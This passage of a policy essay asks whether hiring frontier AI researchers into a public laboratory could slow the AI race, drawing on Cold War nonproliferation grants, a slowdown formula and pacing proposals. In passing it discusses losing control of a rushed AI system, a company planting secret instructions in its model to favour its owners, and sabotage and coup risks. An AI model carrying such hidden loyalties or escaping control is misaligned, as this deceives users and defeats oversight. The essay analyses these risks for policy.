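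Comparing successful applicants with rejected ones would be fairer, because both groups wanted Western money. But only about 72 people in the survey had been rejected, and in the talk, Ball grouped them with the scientists who had never applied.

What people say in a survey also differs greatly from what they do. A scientist can easily say he would consider moving to Iran, but to go he needs an employer there, a way to leave Russia and a family willing to come. Russian law can also keep people who have handled top secrets from travelling abroad for years. Other respondents may have hidden their interest, particularly grant recipients, who had a reason to give reassuring answers because the survey was funded through the same US programme that supported the Moscow center.

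The scientists' actual behaviour looks less alarming than their answers. A fifth of the senior weapons scientists would be 6,000 to 15,000 people, but Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, reports that few Russian weapons specialists had sold their secrets, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to become traders and handymen. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a biological weapons institute who was desperate for work in 1992, did offer his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow, but reportedly without success, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

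The lack of known sales isn't very reassuring, though, because a successful sale would be secret and one expert can matter a great deal. In 2011 reports linked Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had spent three decades at Nechai's laboratory, to Iran's nuclear programme. The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) notes that he denied helping the programme and said his work at the laboratory had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

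Scientists can also spread what they know without leaving their country. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a programme that trained Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg. The Russian government closed the programme in 1998 on national security grounds. Paying the teachers to stay in Russia wouldn't have prevented the training.

### Who was getting the money?

In 2007 GAO examined a related American programme, the Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to develop civilian technology with US companies. The Moscow center passed on some of the payments but didn't run the programme.

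The department claimed to have supported more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians. For *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), GAO looked at 207 of the programme's 929 projects and could get full payment records for 97, covering 6,453 people. Of these, 54% had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction, and they received about $10 million of the $25 million paid out. GAO also found that 15% of the participants were born in 1970 or later, too young to have contributed much to Soviet weapons.

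The department checked people's backgrounds in up to ten stages of review, but it had hardly any reliable information about them. The Russian government wouldn't provide CVs for scientists on projects funded through the Moscow center. The department approved one project with 27 named participants and ended up paying 152 people. In another case, an American laboratory official was confident that he was supporting former biological weapons scientists until GAO visited the institute and the project leader there said the institute had never worked on such weapons.

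Some officials disputed GAO's approach. When an audit found that 90% of the people on one project lacked weapons experience, staff at the American laboratory running it said the participants were under orders not to discuss such work. This was plausible, since people who have worked on secret weapons have good reason to leave that part of a form blank. But GAO found that scientists on the same project had been free to declare their experience. If the forms were unreliable, the department had no better way of knowing whom it was paying.

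Staff at Livermore argued that the programme should include young scientists because older colleagues could pass weapons expertise on to them. That is a fair account of how tacit knowledge spreads, but it would justify paying an almost unlimited number of people.

The American programme was meant to reduce the threat from weapons institutes, but it was also helping to staff them. Officials at ten of the 22 institutes GAO contacted said that the money helped them recruit and keep young scientists, some of whom might otherwise have emigrated to the United States or Western Europe. Some institutes that received US aid were also involved in building Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr, which angered members of Congress. GAO recommended a full reassessment of the programme, but the department thought it had already done one.

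### Why modest grants wouldn't hold AI researchers

The Moscow center could retain weapons scientists at low cost because they had few alternatives. Their other options were jobs that weren't paying their salaries, odd jobs, and a remote chance of work in a country where few of them wanted to live. Frontier AI researchers can legally work for any of several rich companies, many of them within a short drive of one another.

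OpenAI's average stock award of $1.5 million a year is about $6,000 per working day. The $7,500 that the Moscow center paid per scientist would cover little more than one day of that. The center's grants, $569 million in total, would match the award for 300 researchers for about 15 months.

The Moscow center's donors also had an easier goal. They wanted to stop scientists from moving to a few hostile countries and would have been happy for them to join a pharmaceutical company. A public AI laboratory meant to slow the race would have to keep researchers out of the best jobs in their field. Part-time grants like the Moscow center's wouldn't do that, because researchers could keep those jobs while doing some public research.

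Non-financial benefits might work better for AI researchers. Western grants also brought weapons scientists foreign colleagues, conference travel and recognition for civilian work, which may be why those grants seemed to make a difference when Russian grants didn't. AI researchers already have most of these things, so a public laboratory would have to offer something rarer, such as access to rival companies' unreleased models.

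### Finding the people who matter

A government that wanted to hire the right AI researchers would have trouble identifying them, the same problem that GAO found in Russia. A job title such as "member of technical staff" doesn't show whether somebody knows how to manage a huge training run or maintains the software around it. The researchers' managers are best placed to tell, but they have a strong incentive to nominate staff they can spare. Russian institute directors had a similar incentive, since any foreign grant helped their budgets whether or not the recipient knew how to build a weapon.

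Salaries would give an AI laboratory one clue that officials in Russia didn't have. When Meta offers a researcher tens of millions of dollars, it probably has a good idea of what they can do. A laboratory could pay an independent panel of former frontier researchers to interpret such offers and interview candidates. But besides technical knowledge, companies pay for leadership, reputation and the ability to attract other recruits. A young engineer on ordinary pay may know more about why the last training run succeeded than the famous scientist she works under.

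## Would the race slow, or gain another competitor?

If a government identified and recruited the right researchers, whether the race slowed would depend largely on what happened to the companies. A public laboratory working alongside the companies would slow them only by depriving them of people and know-how, which they would try to replace. A centralised project would absorb the companies and end the competition between them, but the government would then decide how fast to go.

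### A rough formula for a laboratory beside the companies

Suppose a share *s* of the companies' research labour leaves for the public laboratory, and the companies replace a fraction *r* of the lost work. Some of the laboratory's results reach the companies through publications or departing staff, and make up for a further fraction *k*. The companies' research labour then falls by s × (1 − r − k).

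Progress falls by less than this, because it also depends on chips and data. Let *e* be the percentage by which progress slows when research labour falls by 1%. For small changes, the companies slow down by about:

s × e × (1 − r − k)

For example, a tenth of research labour might leave (s = 0.10), with e at 0.4, r at 0.5 and k at 0.2. The companies' labour would then fall by 3% overall and their progress by 1.2%, so they would need about four extra days to make a year's progress. None of these numbers was measured, and the table shows how much the answer changes with them.

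| Illustrative case | s | e | r | k | Change in the companies' pace | Effect on the time for a year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.2% | 4 days longer |
| Recruits are hard to replace, and the laboratory shares little | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −2.8% | 11 days longer |
| The laboratory hires three times as many people | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −3.6% | 14 days longer |
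| Recruits are easy to replace, and the laboratory shares a lot | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | +0.8% | 3 days shorter |

The laboratory speeds up the companies whenever r and k total more than 1. If it brought together researchers from five companies, they might find things none of the five would have found alone. If they then published everything, k could exceed 1 by itself.

The slowdown would probably be greatest at the start. Before the companies replaced anyone, r would be zero and the starting example would give a fall of 3.2%. Later, r would rise as new hires learned the job, and k would rise as the laboratory's staff published their work or returned to industry.

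The formula includes only the companies' progress. If the laboratory trained frontier models itself, it might reach a new level of ability before any company did, and the companies might spend more to stay ahead of it. Los Alamos and Livermore competed hard with each other even though neither had anything to sell.

### What happens when a field loses a star

The best evidence on how well others make up for a lost researcher comes from studies of scientists who died suddenly. Researchers may resign because a project is already failing, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of their leaving. An unexpected death usually has nothing to do with how the research was going.

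In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang followed the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% on average and didn't recover. Collaborators who had worked on the most similar topics lost the most, which suggests that losing the star's ideas hurt their output more than losing the star's contacts.

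A laboratory that hired star researchers would therefore reduce a company's output by more than the work of the people it hired. If a star with 20 close collaborators leaves and each collaborator's output falls by 6%, the team also loses the equivalent of 1.2 collaborators' work.

But a field can do well even when a star's own team suffers. Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the fields of 452 such scientists in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). After a star died, collaborators published much less in the field, while outsiders who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. The outsiders' papers were also unusually likely to become highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the star's leadership while he or she was alive.

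A star AI researcher who took a public job would be easier to do without than one who died. She could still publish and talk to former colleagues, and her company could offer millions of dollars for a replacement. But a laboratory that hired 300 people at once would also take many of the possible replacements, who would still be available after a single death. And newcomers to frontier AI need a company's chips, so they can't take over a field as easily as a biologist with a grant can.

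### How much depends on people rather than chips

The value of e is low if chips are scarcer than good researchers, because a company that loses staff can still use all its chips with the people who remain. It is high if good researchers are scarcer.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI developers from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far compute can substitute for researchers. In one of their two models, more compute could make up for having fewer researchers, but in the other, which accounted for the growing amount of compute that frontier experiments need, developers needed both.

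Two statements from Anthropic give a very rough upper limit on e. Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, raised their output about fourfold, according to gentic.news. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company said AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. If a fourfold increase in staff output less than doubles the speed of research, e is below 0.5.

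The staff estimate is the weak part of this calculation. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. If output had only doubled, the same reasoning would show only that e is below 1.

### When AI systems do the research

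Anthropic's Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised. For more than 90% of the work, Claude at least did large parts of the task under close direction. It wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

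Anthropic produced these figures from its own records, such as messages on Slack, and it has an interest in how the public sees them. The quarter of the work that Claude leads may also account for less than a quarter of the value, if many of those tasks are routine and people still make the few decisions that determine whether a model succeeds.

Still, AI systems are taking over more than routine coding. In an Anthropic test reported by gentic.news, the best model's choice of the next step in a research session beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024, AI systems could reproduce the results of about 20% of the published papers in one benchmark, and that they had more or less mastered it 15 months later. If this continues, a company that loses a researcher could replace much of her work by running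 more agents, and r would rise.

For a while, though, automation could make certain people harder to replace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude writes code so quickly that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time.

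Suppose a project takes ten weeks, eight for coding and two for review. If a tenth of the reviewers leave, review takes about 2.2 weeks and the whole project takes 2% longer. Now suppose AI makes coding ten times faster, so the project takes 2.8 weeks. Losing a tenth of the reviewers still adds about a day and a half, but that now makes the project 8% longer. Once AI can also do the reviewing, losing reviewers hardly matters.

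Hiring researchers away could therefore have its greatest effect while AI does most of the research but still depends on a few people. Nobody knows how long that period would last. METR points out that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely, so a government that waited for full automation would probably act too late.

In one of Anthropic's scenarios, according to The Decoder, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more, and people still choose the direction. A public laboratory that hired 50 people from such a company would take half of the people directing its work. But the company could offer each of them an enormous amount of money to stay, and thousands of researchers displaced by AI might want the jobs. In another scenario, AI systems build their successors by themselves, and the pace depends on compute. Hiring people would then do almost nothing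 to slow development, so a government that wanted to slow it would have to limit the chips or the systems.

### One project with a lead

A centralised project would leave no companies to hire replacements for the people they lose. Brundage argues for such a project partly because a long lead would give it time for safety work. A long lead would also reduce the danger from smaller developers that skip safety work to catch up, because they still couldn't catch up. Good security engineers and safety researchers, who now each help only one company, could all work on the most capable system.

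The time the project gained would depend on its lead over outside developers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings based on people's votes on chatbot answers. In March, Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points, OpenAI's had 1,481 and Alibaba's had 1,449. The ratings work like those in chess, so the 54-point gap between Anthropic and Alibaba implies that people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58% of the time. That lead looks small, but these votes aren't a good measure of how well a model does research.

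Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that leading American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones and rarely more than a few months apart from one another, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Merging the American companies would remove the pressure from rivals a few months behind, but not the pressure from China.

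If the merged American project starts nine months ahead and then works at half speed while Chinese developers keep their usual pace, the Chinese developers catch up after 18 months, by which time the American project has made nine months' progress. If the project stops altogether, they catch up after nine months. In both cases, the project can delay its progress by nine months before it loses the lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. A nine-month lead alone wouldn't provide that much time.

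The real American lead might last longer, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models. If the American project slowed and stopped selling access to its best systems, those developers would have less to copy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi doubts that China would push the frontier much further by itself if the United States slowed.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, describes how a merged project could lengthen the lead by combining all the companies' chips and moving faster for a while, then use the longer lead to slow down. But the project would have to speed up now in exchange for a promise to be careful later, when stopping would be hardest. Forethought shares Hastings-Woodhouse's concern that a government trying to beat China would find it hard to slow down, even with a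 large lead.

The project might also be slow even if nobody intended it. It would probably have more bureaucracy, and fewer independent teams would mean fewer new ideas. Forethought can't tell whether these effects would outweigh the benefit of combining the chips. Even inside the project, teams might compete with one another.

Competition also has some benefits for safety. Companies look for flaws in one another's models, and publish safety research partly to look responsible. Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason, and other companies then take more interest in the practice. A single employer wouldn't have to compete for cautious researchers. Government rules might reduce the dangers of competition while keeping some of these benefits, so the gain from centralising could be smaller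 than it looks.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's board to limit how much authority AI systems have over research, and to require closer oversight as those systems speed up the research. That would address the part of the race that worries Amodei most.

### A rival with a reason to hurry

China could respond to an American project by setting up its own. If it could centralise faster than the United States, the American lead would shrink. China might also try to slow the American project. Forethought mentions one possibility, a blockade of Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips.

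*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes this danger its main objection to a Manhattan Project for AI. They expect a country to sabotage a rival's AI project if it sees that the rival is close to using AI to dominate it. The sabotage could start with spying and cyberattacks on training runs, and go as far as bombing data centres. They don't think the United States could hide such a project, because it would need enormous data centres and a lot of electricity.

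"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the threat of sabotage already deters any country from trying to gain control over all the others. That threat gives rivals a reason to hold back, but only if each can see roughly how far the others have got. A government that misjudged a rival's progress might attack too early or not at all. Large private data centres are also possible targets, though an openly military project would presumably worry China more.

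Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They start from a belief held by people who want to race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals have good reason to attack before anyone finishes building it. A government in a hurry is also more likely to lose control of the system, and if it keeps control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

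Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma. Each country prefers restraint as long as it believes the other is holding back too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each would do better by racing whatever the other did. This makes an agreement more realistic, but that depends on both governments seeing the danger in the same way, because a leader who thinks the risk of losing control of AI is tiny would still prefer to win.

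President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" in September, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the proposed slowdown as an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect an American monopoly, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If Chinese officials distrust a plan to go slower, they would probably distrust a secret American laboratory more. The two governments have agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, which could at least help prevent a misunderstanding.

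An international project that included China would remove the main rival. Forethought studied joint projects between governments in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) but doesn't currently plan to take that work further.

The combined project would also be a more attractive target for spies because everything valuable would be in one project, so foreign agencies might attack sooner and with more effort. But it would have fewer buildings and networks to protect than several companies do, and the government could help secure them. Forethought thinks centralising would do more to keep models away from criminals and small states than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

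### Who could check a single project?

Forethought's very tentative best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Forethought presents the work as a rough research note.

With several developers, a company that gave its model secret instructions to favour its owners would risk being caught by experts at other companies. A single project would employ most of the people able to spot such instructions. Without competitors pushing it to sell its best systems, the people running it could also keep AI much more capable than anyone else's. Forethought worries that this would make a coup easier.

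A well-designed project could have safeguards. For example, many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell access, and the law could bar the project from political lobbying. But a government could change the project's rules whenever they became inconvenient, whereas today a company that stops selling good models loses customers to its rivals.

This objection applies much less to a public laboratory working alongside the companies, because the laboratory would add another group of independent experts. The arrangement that would slow the race most reliably would therefore also be the hardest to hold to account. That may matter less if one company is likely to pull far ahead anyway, since power would be concentrated in either case and a public body might be more accountable than a private one.

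### Slowing development directly

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, asks the US government to back international work on technology and rules for controlling how fast automated AI research advances. It doesn't ask for public jobs or an immediate slowdown. The signatories, who include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, argue that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone.

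Amodei's September essay went further, with three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with their governments' support.
3. Those governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including ways to check that everybody was complying.

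NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes one version, in which a developer whose model reached a certain level of ability would need evidence of particular safety properties before developing it further or releasing it. Companies would probably need exemptions from competition law to agree on some of this among themselves. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News.

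Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of the four biggest developers all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. Their agreement may be shallow. Elon Musk said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a release gives the public more time to prepare, but it doesn't stop the company from using the model to build the next one.

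Anthropic has since delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also keeps each new frontier model out of research on more capable models for its first 14 days. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and to let regulators block models that lack adequate safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

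The company also moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security work, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) says dozens had moved and more than 100 others were still moving. On either account, Anthropic has taken more people off capabilities work than most public laboratories could hope to recruit. Those employees kept their shares and didn't need a security clearance, but Anthropic can move them back at any time.

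A delay at one company also leaves its competitors free to carry on. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and mid-November. OpenAI said that pausing training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

A rule that applied to every company would slow them far more than hiring would. To make a year's progress take six weeks longer by hiring alone, a laboratory would have to take about a quarter of all research labour, even if the companies replaced nobody and learned nothing from the laboratory. With r at 0.5 and k at 0.2, as in the starting example, it would have to take about four-fifths. A six-week delay in one large training run would delay progress by less than six weeks, because smaller experiments continue, but still by far more than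 any plausible recruitment drive would.

A waiting period would also have more effect as AI took over more of the research. Suppose a new model would let researchers work 10% faster than the old one. Keeping it out of capabilities research for 75 days would delay progress by about seven days. If the new model would double their speed, the same wait would delay progress by more than five weeks. Hiring people away would probably have less effect over time, as companies became better at replacing them with AI.

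The American Conservative column *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that such rules would protect Anthropic and other established companies from new competitors. That is a real risk, especially if small developers have to follow the same rules. But a rule that covered only the most capable models would fall mainly on companies that can afford to comply. Established companies would also benefit if public laboratories hired away the people a start-up needed.

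### What public experts could add

Somebody has to check that companies follow the rules. The Tech Trenches newsletter post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. Anthropic mentioned a delay in the documents for its stock-market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so it probably did move something, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

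The 14-day wait is harder to check because it exempts safety research. A model that finds errors in training code makes the next system safer and also helps the company build it faster. An inspector would need to understand frontier research well to decide whether a project was safety work, and former frontier researchers are among the few people who could do this.

Private evaluators have some of the skills but less authority. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that embedded bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Zvi reports that the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their secrets. The American Conservative says Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, 20 times CAISI's annual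 budget, and a contract that large gives Accenture a reason not to upset its client.

A government wouldn't need many people to do better. Ten inspectors at each of five companies would be 50 people, and paying them all at the top of the General Schedule would cost about $9.9 million a year, almost exactly CAISI's current funding. If those 50 came from a pool of 1,000 frontier researchers, their absence would slow the companies by about 0.6% under the assumptions of the starting example, or roughly two days a year. If they could enforce a six-week delay on all five companies, their inspections would slow the companies much more than their absence would.

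They would also learn several companies' secrets, so the government would have to limit where they could work afterwards. It could make them wait a year before joining a frontier company, much as Google DeepMind reportedly does with some researchers, though that would put off some candidates. Rotating them between companies would help them compare safety practices, but they would learn more secrets with each rotation.

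Other public researchers could work on the tools that the July letter asks for. An agreement with China would require ways to detect large secret training runs, perhaps from a data centre's electricity use or from features built into the chips. Companies have little commercial reason to develop these methods, and the results wouldn't help them train better models. A public laboratory could therefore share this research with other governments without speeding up the companies it was trying to slow down.
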